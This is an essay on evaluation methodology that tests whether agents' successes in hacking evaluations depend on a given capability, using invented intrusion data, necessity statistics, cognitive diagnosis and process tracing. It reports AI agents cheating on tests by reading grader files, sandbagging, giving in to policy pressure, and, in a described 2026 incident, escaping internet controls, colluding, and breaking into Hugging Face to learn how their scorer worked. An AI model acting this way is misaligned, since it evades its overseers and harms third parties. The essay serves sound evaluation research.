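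A useful criterion is whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. An answer key, a scoring program or a published solution to the exercise exists only because of the test, so a success that depends on one is no evidence that the agent could do the harm elsewhere, and the evaluator should remove that success from the data on harm. Real networks also contain poorly protected neighbouring computers, so a success that depends on one should stay in the data, even if the agent broke the rules and the evaluator rejects the run as a measure of the intended skill.

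This differs from asking whether the agent cheated, since an existing proof is equally useful whether or not consulting it was cheating. Phan and colleagues point out that consulting one can be appropriate when a user simply wants a proof, but is cheating when the user expects independent work.

Internet access is a harder case. Attackers can't look up a published solution for a company's private network, as they could for a Cybench exercise, but they do read about known software flaws. Kouremetis and colleagues drew roughly this line, counting searches for an exercise's solution as cheating but not research into general techniques. AISI says it enabled internet access in one of its tests to match what a capable human attacker could do.

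Applying the criterion requires judgement about what real targets are like. Levy's warning about dismissing unwelcome evidence applies here too, because an evaluator could call every inconvenient shortcut artificial. Having someone classify the shortcuts without knowing which runs lacked A helps guard against this. It also helps to ask whether real targets share the general weakness, such as carelessly stored passwords, rather than its exact form in the exercise.

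### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal hacking tests on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

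For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198.

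Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. That shortcut existed only because the test had a flag, so taking it is no evidence that they could break into the software they were supposed to attack. At Hugging Face, however, the agents exploited real weaknesses to break into real systems. By the criterion, the evaluator should reject these runs as successes at the assigned tasks but record the break-in as real harm.

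The break-in also didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's scorer checked only for the correct flag, although the agents believed it also checked how they had found the flag. An evaluator who read only the runs that newly passed could have missed the most harmful thing the agents did. Failed and disqualified runs therefore need checking for harm too.

Agents outside a test have no scorer to fool, which gives them less reason to attack without being asked. But a person who wanted a break-in could still ask an agent for one.

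A stronger objection is that the route may have been open in OpenAI's internal tests but closed, or at least much harder to use, for its customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not set out to confirm the report's claims. Even if this one is correct, guardrails on one company's products don't protect against similar models that run without them. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. An evaluator who applies the criterion should therefore specify where outside the test the shortcut would exist.

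### Help from people, tools and other agents

Once a success has passed these checks, the next step is to find out whether the capability was really missing or came from somewhere else. In one of the board-game tasks designed by Phan and colleagues, an agent could secretly consult a chess engine, a program that plays chess extremely well. The agent might then win without being good at chess itself, but the win would still depend on the engine's good play.

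Similarly, suppose an agent got into the invented network by using a ready-made exploit that was already there. That success would contradict the claim that an agent must be able to write exploits, but it wouldn't show that the intrusion needs no exploit. An inability argument would then depend mainly on whether attackers could get the same exploit and give it to a system that can't write its own.

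People can also help an agent without meaning to. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, the user revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent adjusted its calculation until the result began with those characters.

Even telling an agent whether its answer is right can help a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

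The paper treats such feedback as most realistic where something outside the model can verify the answer, for example by running code. Hackers usually find out quickly whether they got in, but someone planning a fraud may not find out that a step was wrong until it is too late to correct it.

Help can also come from other agents. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A coder who read only one transcript might conclude that an agent had succeeded without a capability when another agent had supplied it. So a claim that capability A is necessary should specify whether the model, the model with its tools, or a whole group of agents must have it.

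### Capabilities that a component test missed

An agent may fail a component test for a capability it has because its budget is too small, the testers do a poor job of bringing out what it can do (poor elicitation), it refuses the task, or it deliberately underperforms.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied the effect of budget by raising the number of tokens that models could use. The effect varied greatly between tests:

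| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both that test and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a finding that a model cannot solve an exercise holds only for that budget. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a fixed small budget may increasingly underestimate what new models can do.

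Finding no improvement from a larger budget is also easy to overinterpret, because a different set-up might still bring one. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple kind of agent for all their main tests and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

The study counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which helps to exclude lucky successes. But five failures are not strong evidence of inability. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 attempts for the probability of failing every one to drop below 5%.

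Elicitation can matter as much as budget. Kouremetis and colleagues found that telling models not to cheat raised the average rate of clean solves from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder wording and to 34.4% with wording that included a threat. An evaluator who used only the runs without these instructions would have underestimated what the models could do without cheating. With the milder wording, one model, Grok 4.20, ended most of its 23 runs almost immediately and never used a tool in 13 of them. The authors excluded all 23 because none contained a valid attempt. An evaluator who hadn't read the transcripts could have mistaken these runs for evidence of inability.

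Refusals can hide a capability in the same way, so AISI switches off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests in some of its tests. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards. If such a version isn't available, refusals should count as missing data, not failures.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because it can look like an ordinary failure. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that AISI found models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. This is evidence that models can sandbag, but not that they do so unprompted. Comparing the component test with the agent's other runs provides a partial check. If an agent fails a test of exploit writing but writes working exploits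 during intrusions, the test has missed a skill the agent has. This check doesn't work if the agent conceals the skill in every run.

Component tests can also produce false positives. An agent that looks up the answers may pass a test of exploit writing without being able to write an exploit. If it later succeeds at the intrusion by another route, the evaluator will think it had A but didn't use it, and will miss the stronger kind of deviant success.

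### The invented data after checking

The imaginary team now applies these checks to its five deviant successes. In one run, the agent read the grader's files and used them to satisfy the automatic check without reaching the data. A real company's network has no such files, so the run fails the criterion and the team removes it from the successes. In another, the agent wrote an exploit that the first coding had missed, so the team moves that run to the typical successes. The other three runs remain deviant successes.

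The effect on the data can be expressed as the consistency of necessity, the share of successes in which the claimed condition is present.

| Stage | Successes with A | Successes without A | Consistency of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coding | 35 | 5 | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Without the run that read the grader's files | 35 | 4 | 35/39 = 0.897 |
| With the miscoded run corrected | 36 | 3 | 36/39 = 0.923 |

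This score depends only on successes, so it is the same whether the team counts the removed run as a failure or leaves it out of the data. If the team had kept the run as a success, consistency would have been 36/40, or 0.900.

Both corrections favoured the team's claim because it checked only the deviant runs, and removing a deviant success or finding A in one can only raise the score. The team therefore has to check the 35 typical successes just as strictly, preferably using coders who don't know the claim. In this example, they find nothing to correct. If ten of the 36 successes with A had also been false, consistency would have fallen to 26/29, or 0.897. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, more than a third of the passes without an anti-cheating instruction involved cheating, so ten would not have been surprising.

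The team also reads the 160 failures and finds none in which an agent reached the data but the automatic check missed it. That leaves three real successes in which the agent didn't write an exploit. The transcripts don't show whether those agents could have written one, and with only three such runs out of 39, luck or a remaining coding error might still explain them.

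## How many deviant successes error and luck would produce

The imaginary team now has 39 successful intrusions, including three in which the agent wrote no exploit. Whether three is a lot depends on how often coders overlook exploits and how often agents get lucky. It also depends on what the team meant by saying that every success requires A, since some researchers allow a few exceptions to a necessary condition.

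### Necessity with and without exceptions

A deterministic necessary condition has no exceptions, so one genuine success without it refutes the claim. A probabilistic necessary condition is present in nearly every success. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a translation of a 1998 article, defines both by the probability that the condition was present, given that the outcome occurred. This probability is exactly 1 for deterministic necessity and c, a number just below 1, for probabilistic necessity.

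Dion uses Bayes' rule to work out how many cases a researcher needs. Suppose the researcher initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that A is deterministically necessary, and that A is present in only half of all successes. Under the first, every success has A. Under the second, a success has A with probability 0.5. Observing one success with A therefore raises the probability of necessity from 0.5 to 0.67, and observing five in a row raises it above 0.95. One genuine success without A reduces it to zero, however many successes with A came before.

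Ruling out a rival hypothesis that is close to necessity takes far more cases. If the rival is that A is present in 90% of successes, the researcher needs nearly 30 successes in a row with A to reach the same confidence. If the rival is that A is present in 95% of successes, the researcher needs more than 50.

The invented data have the same limitation. Getting 36 successes with A and 3 without is about 11 million times as probable if A is present in 95% of successes as if it is present in 50%, but slightly less probable than if it is present in 90%. The team can therefore be sure that successful agents usually write exploits, but it can't tell whether the exceptions make up 5% or 10% of successes.

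Many social scientists see little point in testing for deterministic necessity. *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses* (2006) assumes that deterministic tests are inappropriate in the social world. But Dion argues that only research can show whether a particular condition has exceptions. He also argues that deterministic necessity is compatible with a world full of chance, because a necessary condition determines only what is possible. For example, a lottery draw is random, but nobody can win without a ticket.

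Dion's best argument is that researchers who expect a few exceptions may dismiss one as an accident and learn nothing from it. His example is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who asked why arguments against slavery became more popular in the United States between 1843 and 1857, although economic historians considered those years prosperous. This is puzzling only if a bad economy is necessary for economic arguments to succeed politically. Fogel looked further and found a hidden depression among northern workers, who may have been the decisive voters.

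The example also shows a risk of this approach, since a researcher who looks hard enough can probably find a depression in any period. Dion himself warns that sceptics won't accept a necessary condition whose definition can be stretched without limit. An evaluator who rereads three deviant transcripts looking for an exploit should therefore decide beforehand what counts as one, because otherwise any unusual command might qualify.

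The argument for allowing exceptions is that a strict rule can discard a very informative regularity because of one odd case, which may itself be an error. *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online textbook on QCA, asks whether 100 cases that fit and one that doesn't should count as overwhelming, if incomplete, evidence of necessity.

A dispute about revolutions shows how much can depend on this choice. Theda Skocpol's theory, simplified, is that social revolutions happen only when the state is in crisis. Barbara Geddes tested it on Latin America, using defeat in war or loss of territory as the sign of a foreign threat. Bolivia's 1952 revolution fitted the theory, but Mexico and Nicaragua had suffered no such defeat in the 20 years before their revolutions of 1910 and 1979. Sekhon, a political scientist, objects that Geddes's evidence is compelling only if the relationship is deterministic.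 This objection may save the claim that foreign threats make revolutions more likely, but not the claim that nearly every revolution follows a defeat, because two of these three didn't.

Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), a newer method, allows for both deterministic necessity and "typicality" necessity, which permits exceptions, according to *Theory*, a chapter of an online guide to NCA. The method can also handle conditions and outcomes that vary by degree. Researchers plot the outcome against the condition, look for an empty corner where cases with a high outcome and a low condition would be, and mark its edge with a "ceiling line". Evaluators could use such a plot to estimate the minimum score an agent needs on a test of exploit writing to reach a given stage of the intrusion.

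The guide recommends asking whether one can imagine cases with the outcome but without the condition. If such cases would be common, the condition isn't necessary. If they would be rare, the researcher can use them to define where the theory applies. For example, understanding English seems necessary for reading an English book, but someone could read a translation, so the researcher can restrict the claim to people who read the original.

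The imaginary team could similarly restrict its claim to networks without exposed passwords, but that would offer little reassurance about an attacker who can choose a network that has them.

### The share of exceptions and the success rate without A

*Analysis of necessity* quotes two definitions from Braumoeller and Goertz (2000). In the first, X is necessary for Y if X is always present when Y occurs. In the second, X is necessary for Y if Y does not occur in the absence of X. The definitions are equivalent if there are no exceptions. If there are exceptions, the definitions give different exception rates, because the first rate is calculated over successes and the second over runs without the condition.

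| Invented data | Successes | Failures | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote an exploit | 36 | 81 | 117 | 30.8% |
| Agent wrote no exploit | 3 | 80 | 83 | 3.6% |

Three of the 39 successes (7.7%) came from runs without an exploit. There were 83 such runs, so their success rate was 3.6%.

The share of exceptions depends heavily on how often agents try the task without A. Suppose both success rates stayed the same, but agents wrote exploits in only 20 of the 200 runs. The team would expect about six successes with an exploit and between six and seven without. The consistency of necessity would fall from 0.923 to about one half, even though writing an exploit would improve the chance of success as much as before.

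Successes are enough to test deterministic necessity, as Dion points out, but the team also needs the failures to estimate the danger from agents without A. If an agent that can't write exploits succeeded in 3.6% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts would give it a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A small exception rate may therefore still be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat.

The 3.6% figure is only a rough guide to what such an agent could do, because the agents chose whether to write an exploit. Some may have written none because they found a password at once, and others because they gave up early.

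### How many exploits the coders would have to miss

Suppose that A really is necessary. Then the agent used an exploit in all 39 successes, and coders overlooked it in the three that look deviant. If they miss each exploit with probability m, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k misses is

C(39, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(39 − k)

where C(39, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 39. The probability of three or more misses is 1 minus the probabilities of zero, one and two. If m is 5%, this is 1 − 0.135 − 0.278 − 0.278, or about 0.31. If m is 1%, it is 1 − 0.676 − 0.266 − 0.051, or about 0.007.

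| Share of exploits that coders miss | Expected misses in 39 successes | Probability of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.76 |

Three apparent exceptions are unremarkable if coders miss one exploit in 20, but they are strong evidence against necessity if coders miss only one in 100. The p-value falls below the conventional 0.05 threshold when the miss rate is below about 2.1%. These figures show how surprising the data would be if A were necessary, not the probability that A is necessary.

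The team can't work out the miss rate from the disputed runs, because the estimate depends on whether those runs contain exploits, which is the question it is supposed to settle. In its first coding, the team missed one exploit that it later found, which suggests a rate of 1 in 36, or 2.8%. But this rate is correct only if the three remaining runs contain no exploit. If all three do, the coders missed 4 in 39, or about 10%.

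A better method is to give the coders transcripts in which the agent is known to have used an exploit. The team could produce these on a stripped-down network with no other way in and mix them with ordinary transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the coders would have to go through 299 exploit transcripts without a miss. For a rate below 5%, 59 would be enough.

Few researchers seem to do this. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, a critique of how social scientists use QCA, says that very few of them consider possible measurement error.

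False successes need a separate calculation because they arise among the 83 runs without an exploit. If A is necessary, all 83 really failed. Suppose the automatic check and the team's review together wrongly passed 1% of such runs. The probability of three or more false successes would be 0.05. If the coders also missed 1% of exploits, the probability of at least three apparent exceptions from both sources combined would be about 0.12. A team that tested each kind of error separately might reject both explanations even though the combination was plausible.

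### When errors share a source

The binomial calculation requires the errors to be independent, and often they aren't. A coder who doesn't recognise a type of exploit will overlook it every time. One model may describe its actions so briefly that its exploits are easy to miss. A single badly built network may also let several agents pass without reaching the data.

Suppose the 39 successes consist of 13 groups of three very similar runs. Coders either recognise the exploits in all three runs of a group or miss them all, and they miss 1% of groups. The average miss rate is still 1%, but a single mistake now produces three apparent exceptions. The probability of at least three exceptions is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 0.12, compared with 0.007 when errors are independent.

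The team should therefore check whether its three deviant successes share a model, a task or a coder. A second coder who doesn't know the first results would help catch the first coder's errors. If all three successes come from one model on one network, they are closer to one observation than three. The route may still be real, since three agents that used the same exposed password did all get in. But the team would have discovered it only once, and would know little about whether it works for other models or on other networks.

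### Rerunning the deviant configuration

Even if the coding is right, the agent may have been lucky. The most direct way to find out is to repeat the run many times with the same model, tools and kind of network, and without exploits. The random parts need to vary between runs, because if the software reproduces the same random choices, or the same simulated server fails at the same moment, every rerun will repeat the original luck. The new count should exclude the original success, since the team chose that run because it succeeded.

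Suppose the team makes 20 reruns and gets 5 successes. The team can compare two hypotheses, that the agent succeeds by luck in 1% of attempts and that it has a route that works in 30%. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other:

- at 30%, the probability is C(20, 5) × 0.3⁵ × 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.18
- at 1%, it is C(20, 5) × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000013

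The result is therefore about 134,000 times as probable at 30% as at 1%. Even someone who initially thought luck a thousand times more likely than a route should now favour the route by about 134 to 1.

| Successes in 20 reruns | Hypothesis favoured | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 24 to 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 75 to 1 |
| 5 | 30% | about 134,000 to 1 |

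A true rate of 10% would also explain five successes fairly well, so the ratio doesn't show that the rate is 30%. The result favours 30% over 10% by only 5.6 to 1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The team could rule out a fluke rate of 1% with some confidence but would have only a vague idea of how reliable the route is.

Fewer reruns can rule out luck, but they can easily miss a real route. An agent with a 1% success rate would have about a 0.1% chance of meeting McFadyen and colleagues' standard of two successes in five attempts, but an agent with a 30% success rate would have only a 47% chance.

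### Slips, guesses and second strategies

Educational researchers have a similar problem with exams. A student may answer a question correctly without the skills thought necessary, and the researchers want to know whether the student guessed or used another method. To study this, they use cognitive diagnosis models, which use each student's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the student has.

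The best-known simple version is DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It starts with a table called a Q-matrix, which lists the skills that each question requires. Let α be 1 for a skill that the student has and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 for a skill that the question requires and 0 otherwise. For K skills,

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

Here 0⁰ counts as 1, so skills that the question doesn't require have no effect. The result is that η is 1 if the student has every required skill and 0 if any is missing. The probability of a correct answer is

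P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where s is the slip rate, the chance that a student with all the skills gets the question wrong, and g is the guess rate, the chance that a student who lacks at least one gets it right. If g is 0, every required skill is deterministically necessary. If g is small but positive, students can occasionally succeed without one, at a rate comparable to the 3 in 83 of the invented data.

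The corresponding model with an "or" is DINO, in which any one of the listed skills is enough. It uses the same formula for P but replaces η with

ω = 1 − (1 − α₁)^q₁ × (1 − α₂)^q₂ × … × (1 − α_K)^q_K

which is 0 only if the student lacks all the listed skills.

Neither model fits the formula "(A or B or C) and D" if it simply lists all four capabilities. DINA would require all of them, and DINO would let an agent succeed with D alone. The multiple-strategy DINA model of de la Torre and Douglas, in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2008), does fit. It has one Q-matrix for each strategy, calculates a separate η for each, and takes the largest:

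η = max(η₁, η₂, …, η_M)

A student therefore counts as prepared if they have all the skills for at least one of the M strategies. For the intrusion, the strategies would be AD, BD and CD.

De la Torre and Douglas applied the models to 2,144 middle-school students who had answered 15 questions on subtracting fractions. One question was 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. A student can borrow one from the 4, which gives 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, and then subtract the whole numbers and the fractions separately. The student can also convert both numbers to improper fractions and calculate 52/12 − 31/12. Both methods give 1 3/4, but they require different skills.

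In a simulation, the researchers generated answers from students who could use either of two strategies, then analysed them with a model that included only one. Many of the estimated guess rates were too high, because the model counted correct answers reached by the other strategy as guesses. When the simulated students had only one strategy but the model assumed two, some slip rates were too high, because the model classified students as having skills they lacked.

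The same thing could be happening in the invented data. DINA models the capabilities that agents have, but the team's record of which ones they used can stand in for them here. If A and D were the only listed route, the three deviant successes in 83 runs would look like a guess rate of 3.6%. Suppose instead that nobody succeeds by luck, but that in 10 of the 83 runs the agent could get in with credentials, and that this route works as often as exploits do, about 31% of the time. We would then expect about three successes (10 × 0.31). A low average guess rate can therefore hide a second route that works well for a small group of agents.

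In the students' real answers, the estimated guess rate for 2 − 1/3 fell from 0.17 when the model allowed one strategy to 0.06 when it allowed two, while the estimates for the other 14 questions hardly changed. This suggests that some students used the second strategy. But de la Torre and Douglas say they may instead have listed separating a whole number from a fraction as a required skill when the question doesn't require it. A high guess rate can therefore come from another strategy or an unnecessary requirement, as well as from luck.

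The model with one strategy also fitted the data better overall, after a penalty for the greater complexity of the model with two. De la Torre and Douglas suggest that one strategy may have been dominant, or that they were wrong to assume that both strategies had the same slip and guess rates. That assumption would be doubtful for agents too, since logging in with a password is probably more reliable than writing an exploit.

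Models like these can separate luck from a second strategy only with results from several suitable tasks. An agent that guessed right once is no more likely to guess right again, but one that is good at finding credentials should also succeed on other networks with exposed passwords. The choice of tasks also matters. In an example from De la Torre and Douglas, five skills have 32 possible combinations. With one pairing of strategies and questions, the test could distinguish 16 groups of students, and rearranging which questions needed which skills under the second strategy raised this to 23. The imaginary team has only one network, so it would benefit from adding versions that can be entered only by exploits, only with credentials or only by persuasion.

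### Cognitive diagnosis of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply cognitive diagnosis to language models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 hard mathematics problems, after removing models and problems with average scores below 5%. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their texts, then used the models' answers to revise which skills each problem required. For example, they first listed one distance problem only under the range of functions, then added equation solving.

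On average, a model with all the required skills solved a problem 53% of the time, which means a slip rate of about 0.47. The average guess rate was 0.15. The problems printed in the paper ask for a value and list no options, so blind guessing is unlikely to explain a rate that high. Some models may have used another method or remembered the answer, and the list of required skills may be wrong in places. Liu and colleagues mention DINO as the disjunctive alternative but fitted only DINA, so their results can't show how much of the guess rate comes from other methods.

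The simulations also suggest caution about individual models. With 30 skills, 1,000 problems, a slip rate of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.3, the method correctly identified about 98% of individual skills but only around 60% of complete skill profiles. A claim that an agent lacks A but has B and D depends on several skills at once, so the error rate for a single skill understates the chance that the claim is wrong. The 2,765 models also aren't independent of one another, since many are versions of the same base model.

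*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,811 models on 9,523 questions with a more flexible method. A neural network learns how skills combine, with the restriction that more of a skill can never make a correct answer less likely. The method therefore doesn't require choosing between "and" and "or" in advance, but it doesn't produce a readable list of routes.

A language model had assigned the skills to the questions, and three human annotators checked 780 of these assignments. By majority vote, they rejected 128 because the question didn't require the skill. If an evaluator used such assignments with DINA, an unneeded skill could make ordinary successes look like guesses, as may have happened with 2 − 1/3. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which applies cognitive diagnosis to financial language models, relies on experts to define the required skills. Experts may make fewer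 such mistakes, but they can also overlook a second route. The imaginary team's claim about exploits was also an expert judgement.

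## Tracing how the deviant run reached its end

Reruns can show that a success without an exploit was more than luck, but not how the agent got in during the original run. To find out, the imaginary team has to use evidence from each of its three deviant successes to reconstruct the steps that produced it. Social scientists call this kind of single-case reconstruction process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) treats careful description as the method's foundation, because explaining how a situation changed requires knowing what it was at each stage.

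### The four classic tests

Collier sets out four tests of an explanation, adapted from work by Van Evera and Bennett. They differ in whether failing rules the explanation out and whether passing confirms it. The table applies them to the explanation that an agent used credentials to enter the invented network.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
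| Straw in the wind | The agent browsed a shared drive early in the run | Slight support | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The network recorded a login before the agent reached the data | The explanation survives | The explanation is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The agent read a password in a file, then used it to log in | The explanation is confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete record of connections shows a single way in, a login with that password | Confirmed, and the rivals are ruled out | The explanation is ruled out |

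According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. A simulated network may be an exception, since its designers can record every connection.

Collier warns against using the categories rigidly, because the same evidence can serve as different tests depending on what the researcher already knows. The login is a hoop test only if using credentials always leaves a login record. If an agent could copy the access token of someone who had already logged in, a missing record would prove much less.

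### Weighing evidence by likelihood

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary. On their view evidence always supports an explanation to some degree, and the degree depends on how much likelier the evidence is under that explanation than under a rival. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

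This also explains why the tests differ. Suppose the chance of a login record is 0.99 if the agent used credentials and 0.5 if it wrote an exploit. Finding a record favours credentials by only 2 to 1, but finding none favours the exploit by 50 to 1, so the record works like a hoop test. Now suppose agents usually pass passwords between programs without displaying them, so the chance of seeing a stolen password in a login command is 0.2 if the agent used credentials and 0.001 if it wrote an exploit. The password is a smoking gun because seeing it favours credentials by 200 to 1, whereas not seeing it favours the exploit by only 1.25 to 1.

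The rival explanation has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman give the example of suspect A's glove being found at a murder scene. If A is innocent, the glove is surprising when the only other suspect is a stranger, but not very surprising when that suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who might have framed A. So we can't say how likely the glove would be if A didn't do it without deciding who else might have.

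They also recommend treating a statement as evidence that someone made it, not as evidence that it is true. For a transcript, the evidence is "the agent wrote that it used the password", and the evaluator asks how likely the agent would be to write that under each explanation. A closing report that repeats a plan the agent announced earlier adds little evidence, because an agent that had written the plan would probably repeat it anyway.

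Since multiplying many ratios is awkward, Fairfield and Charman convert them to decibels:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 to 1 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is 30, which they suggest as a rough standard for decisive evidence. The weights of successive pieces of evidence can be added. They note that an earlier textbook illustration of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, comes to only 6 decibels.

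Their worked case is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argues that the right-wing opposition gave in because the president had publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. One rival explanation is Chile's consensual party system. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

Government informants said that resistance from the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman give this 30 decibels against the party-system explanation, since the institutions hadn't changed, but only 3 against the explanation about wealthy supporters. Officials also directly credited the president's appeal. Fairfield and Charman give this only 10 decibels against each rival, because officials might have told such a flattering story anyway. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour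 Fairfield's explanation by 10,000 to 1 over the first rival and by about 20 to 1 over the second.

Fairfield and Charman concede the obvious objection that the numbers are partly invented. They also report that a day or two of training isn't enough to use the method well, and that their worked appendix on this one case is longer than the original article, which covered four cases. They see more value in the method for locating disagreements. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the method clarifies the reasoning even for researchers who prefer to leave out the numbers. For the imaginary team, the main benefit is probably that a colleague who still suspects a missed exploit has to say which ratio is wrong.

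### What pass rates leave out

Most of this evidence can come only from an agent's log, but most agent tests report only whether each run passed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that pass rates leave three inferences unchecked. They read hundreds of logs from public tests, grouped the problems they found, and compared them with reports from organisations such as METR and the AI Security Institute.

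| Inference | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability (internal validity) | Agents look up answers, take shortcuts or tamper with the test, which raises scores. Missing tools, grading errors, refusals and deliberate underperformance lower them. | An agent "reproduced" a scientific figure by reading text files instead of running the code |
| From capability to practical use (external validity) | Results depend on the set-up or budget, one obstacle blocks many tasks, partial progress goes unrecorded, or correct work is of poor quality | Maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions to SWE-Bench, a programming test |
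| From capability to safe deployment | An acceptable result hides costly actions, broken rules or dangerous reasoning | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

A deviant success raises the first two problems. The team doesn't know which capability the pass demonstrates, or whether the route would work elsewhere.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that if an agent succeeds, its route shouldn't matter. This has some force for harmful tasks, since a victim whose data has been stolen won't care how the agent got in. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict behaviour, which requires knowing whether the agent would still succeed if the set-up changed slightly. An intrusion that depended on one password file, for example, might fail if that file were deleted.

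They propose four principles. First, the evaluator should choose which inference to check, because this sets the standard of proof. Someone searching for rare disasters, such as deleted databases, mainly needs to avoid missing any and can discard false alarms by hand, whereas someone estimating the effect of a behaviour has to control both kinds of error. Second, the log must contain the parts of the run that the question depends on. Third, the evaluator should write a rubric, a step-by-step rule for labelling transcripts, and check its labels against human ones, preferably on transcripts not used to develop it. Fourth, the evaluator should compare how common the behaviour is in successes and failures, and make no causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

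Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their case study. In it, an agent acts as a customer service representative who talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. The researchers examined 13 models, looking first for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether failed runs should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

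They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, there was a database or grading error. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

That increase came from halving the number of tasks. The agents reliably passed about 10 tasks both times, since an average of 20.8% of 50 is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10. The correction is fair if the excluded tasks were faulty, but it doesn't show that the agents could do the excluded tasks. The rubric for the two models was also applied only to failed runs, so it could reveal faults that lowered scores but not faults that raised them. The imaginary team had the same problem when it first checked only its deviant runs.

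The second half of the study used 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### How reliable automated readers are

Reading 200 long transcripts by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use scanners, which are programs or language models that search logs for a pattern. Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. They recommend having the scanner write its explanation before its label and cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. They also advise checking a sample of the transcripts the scanner didn't flag, to find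 cases it missed.

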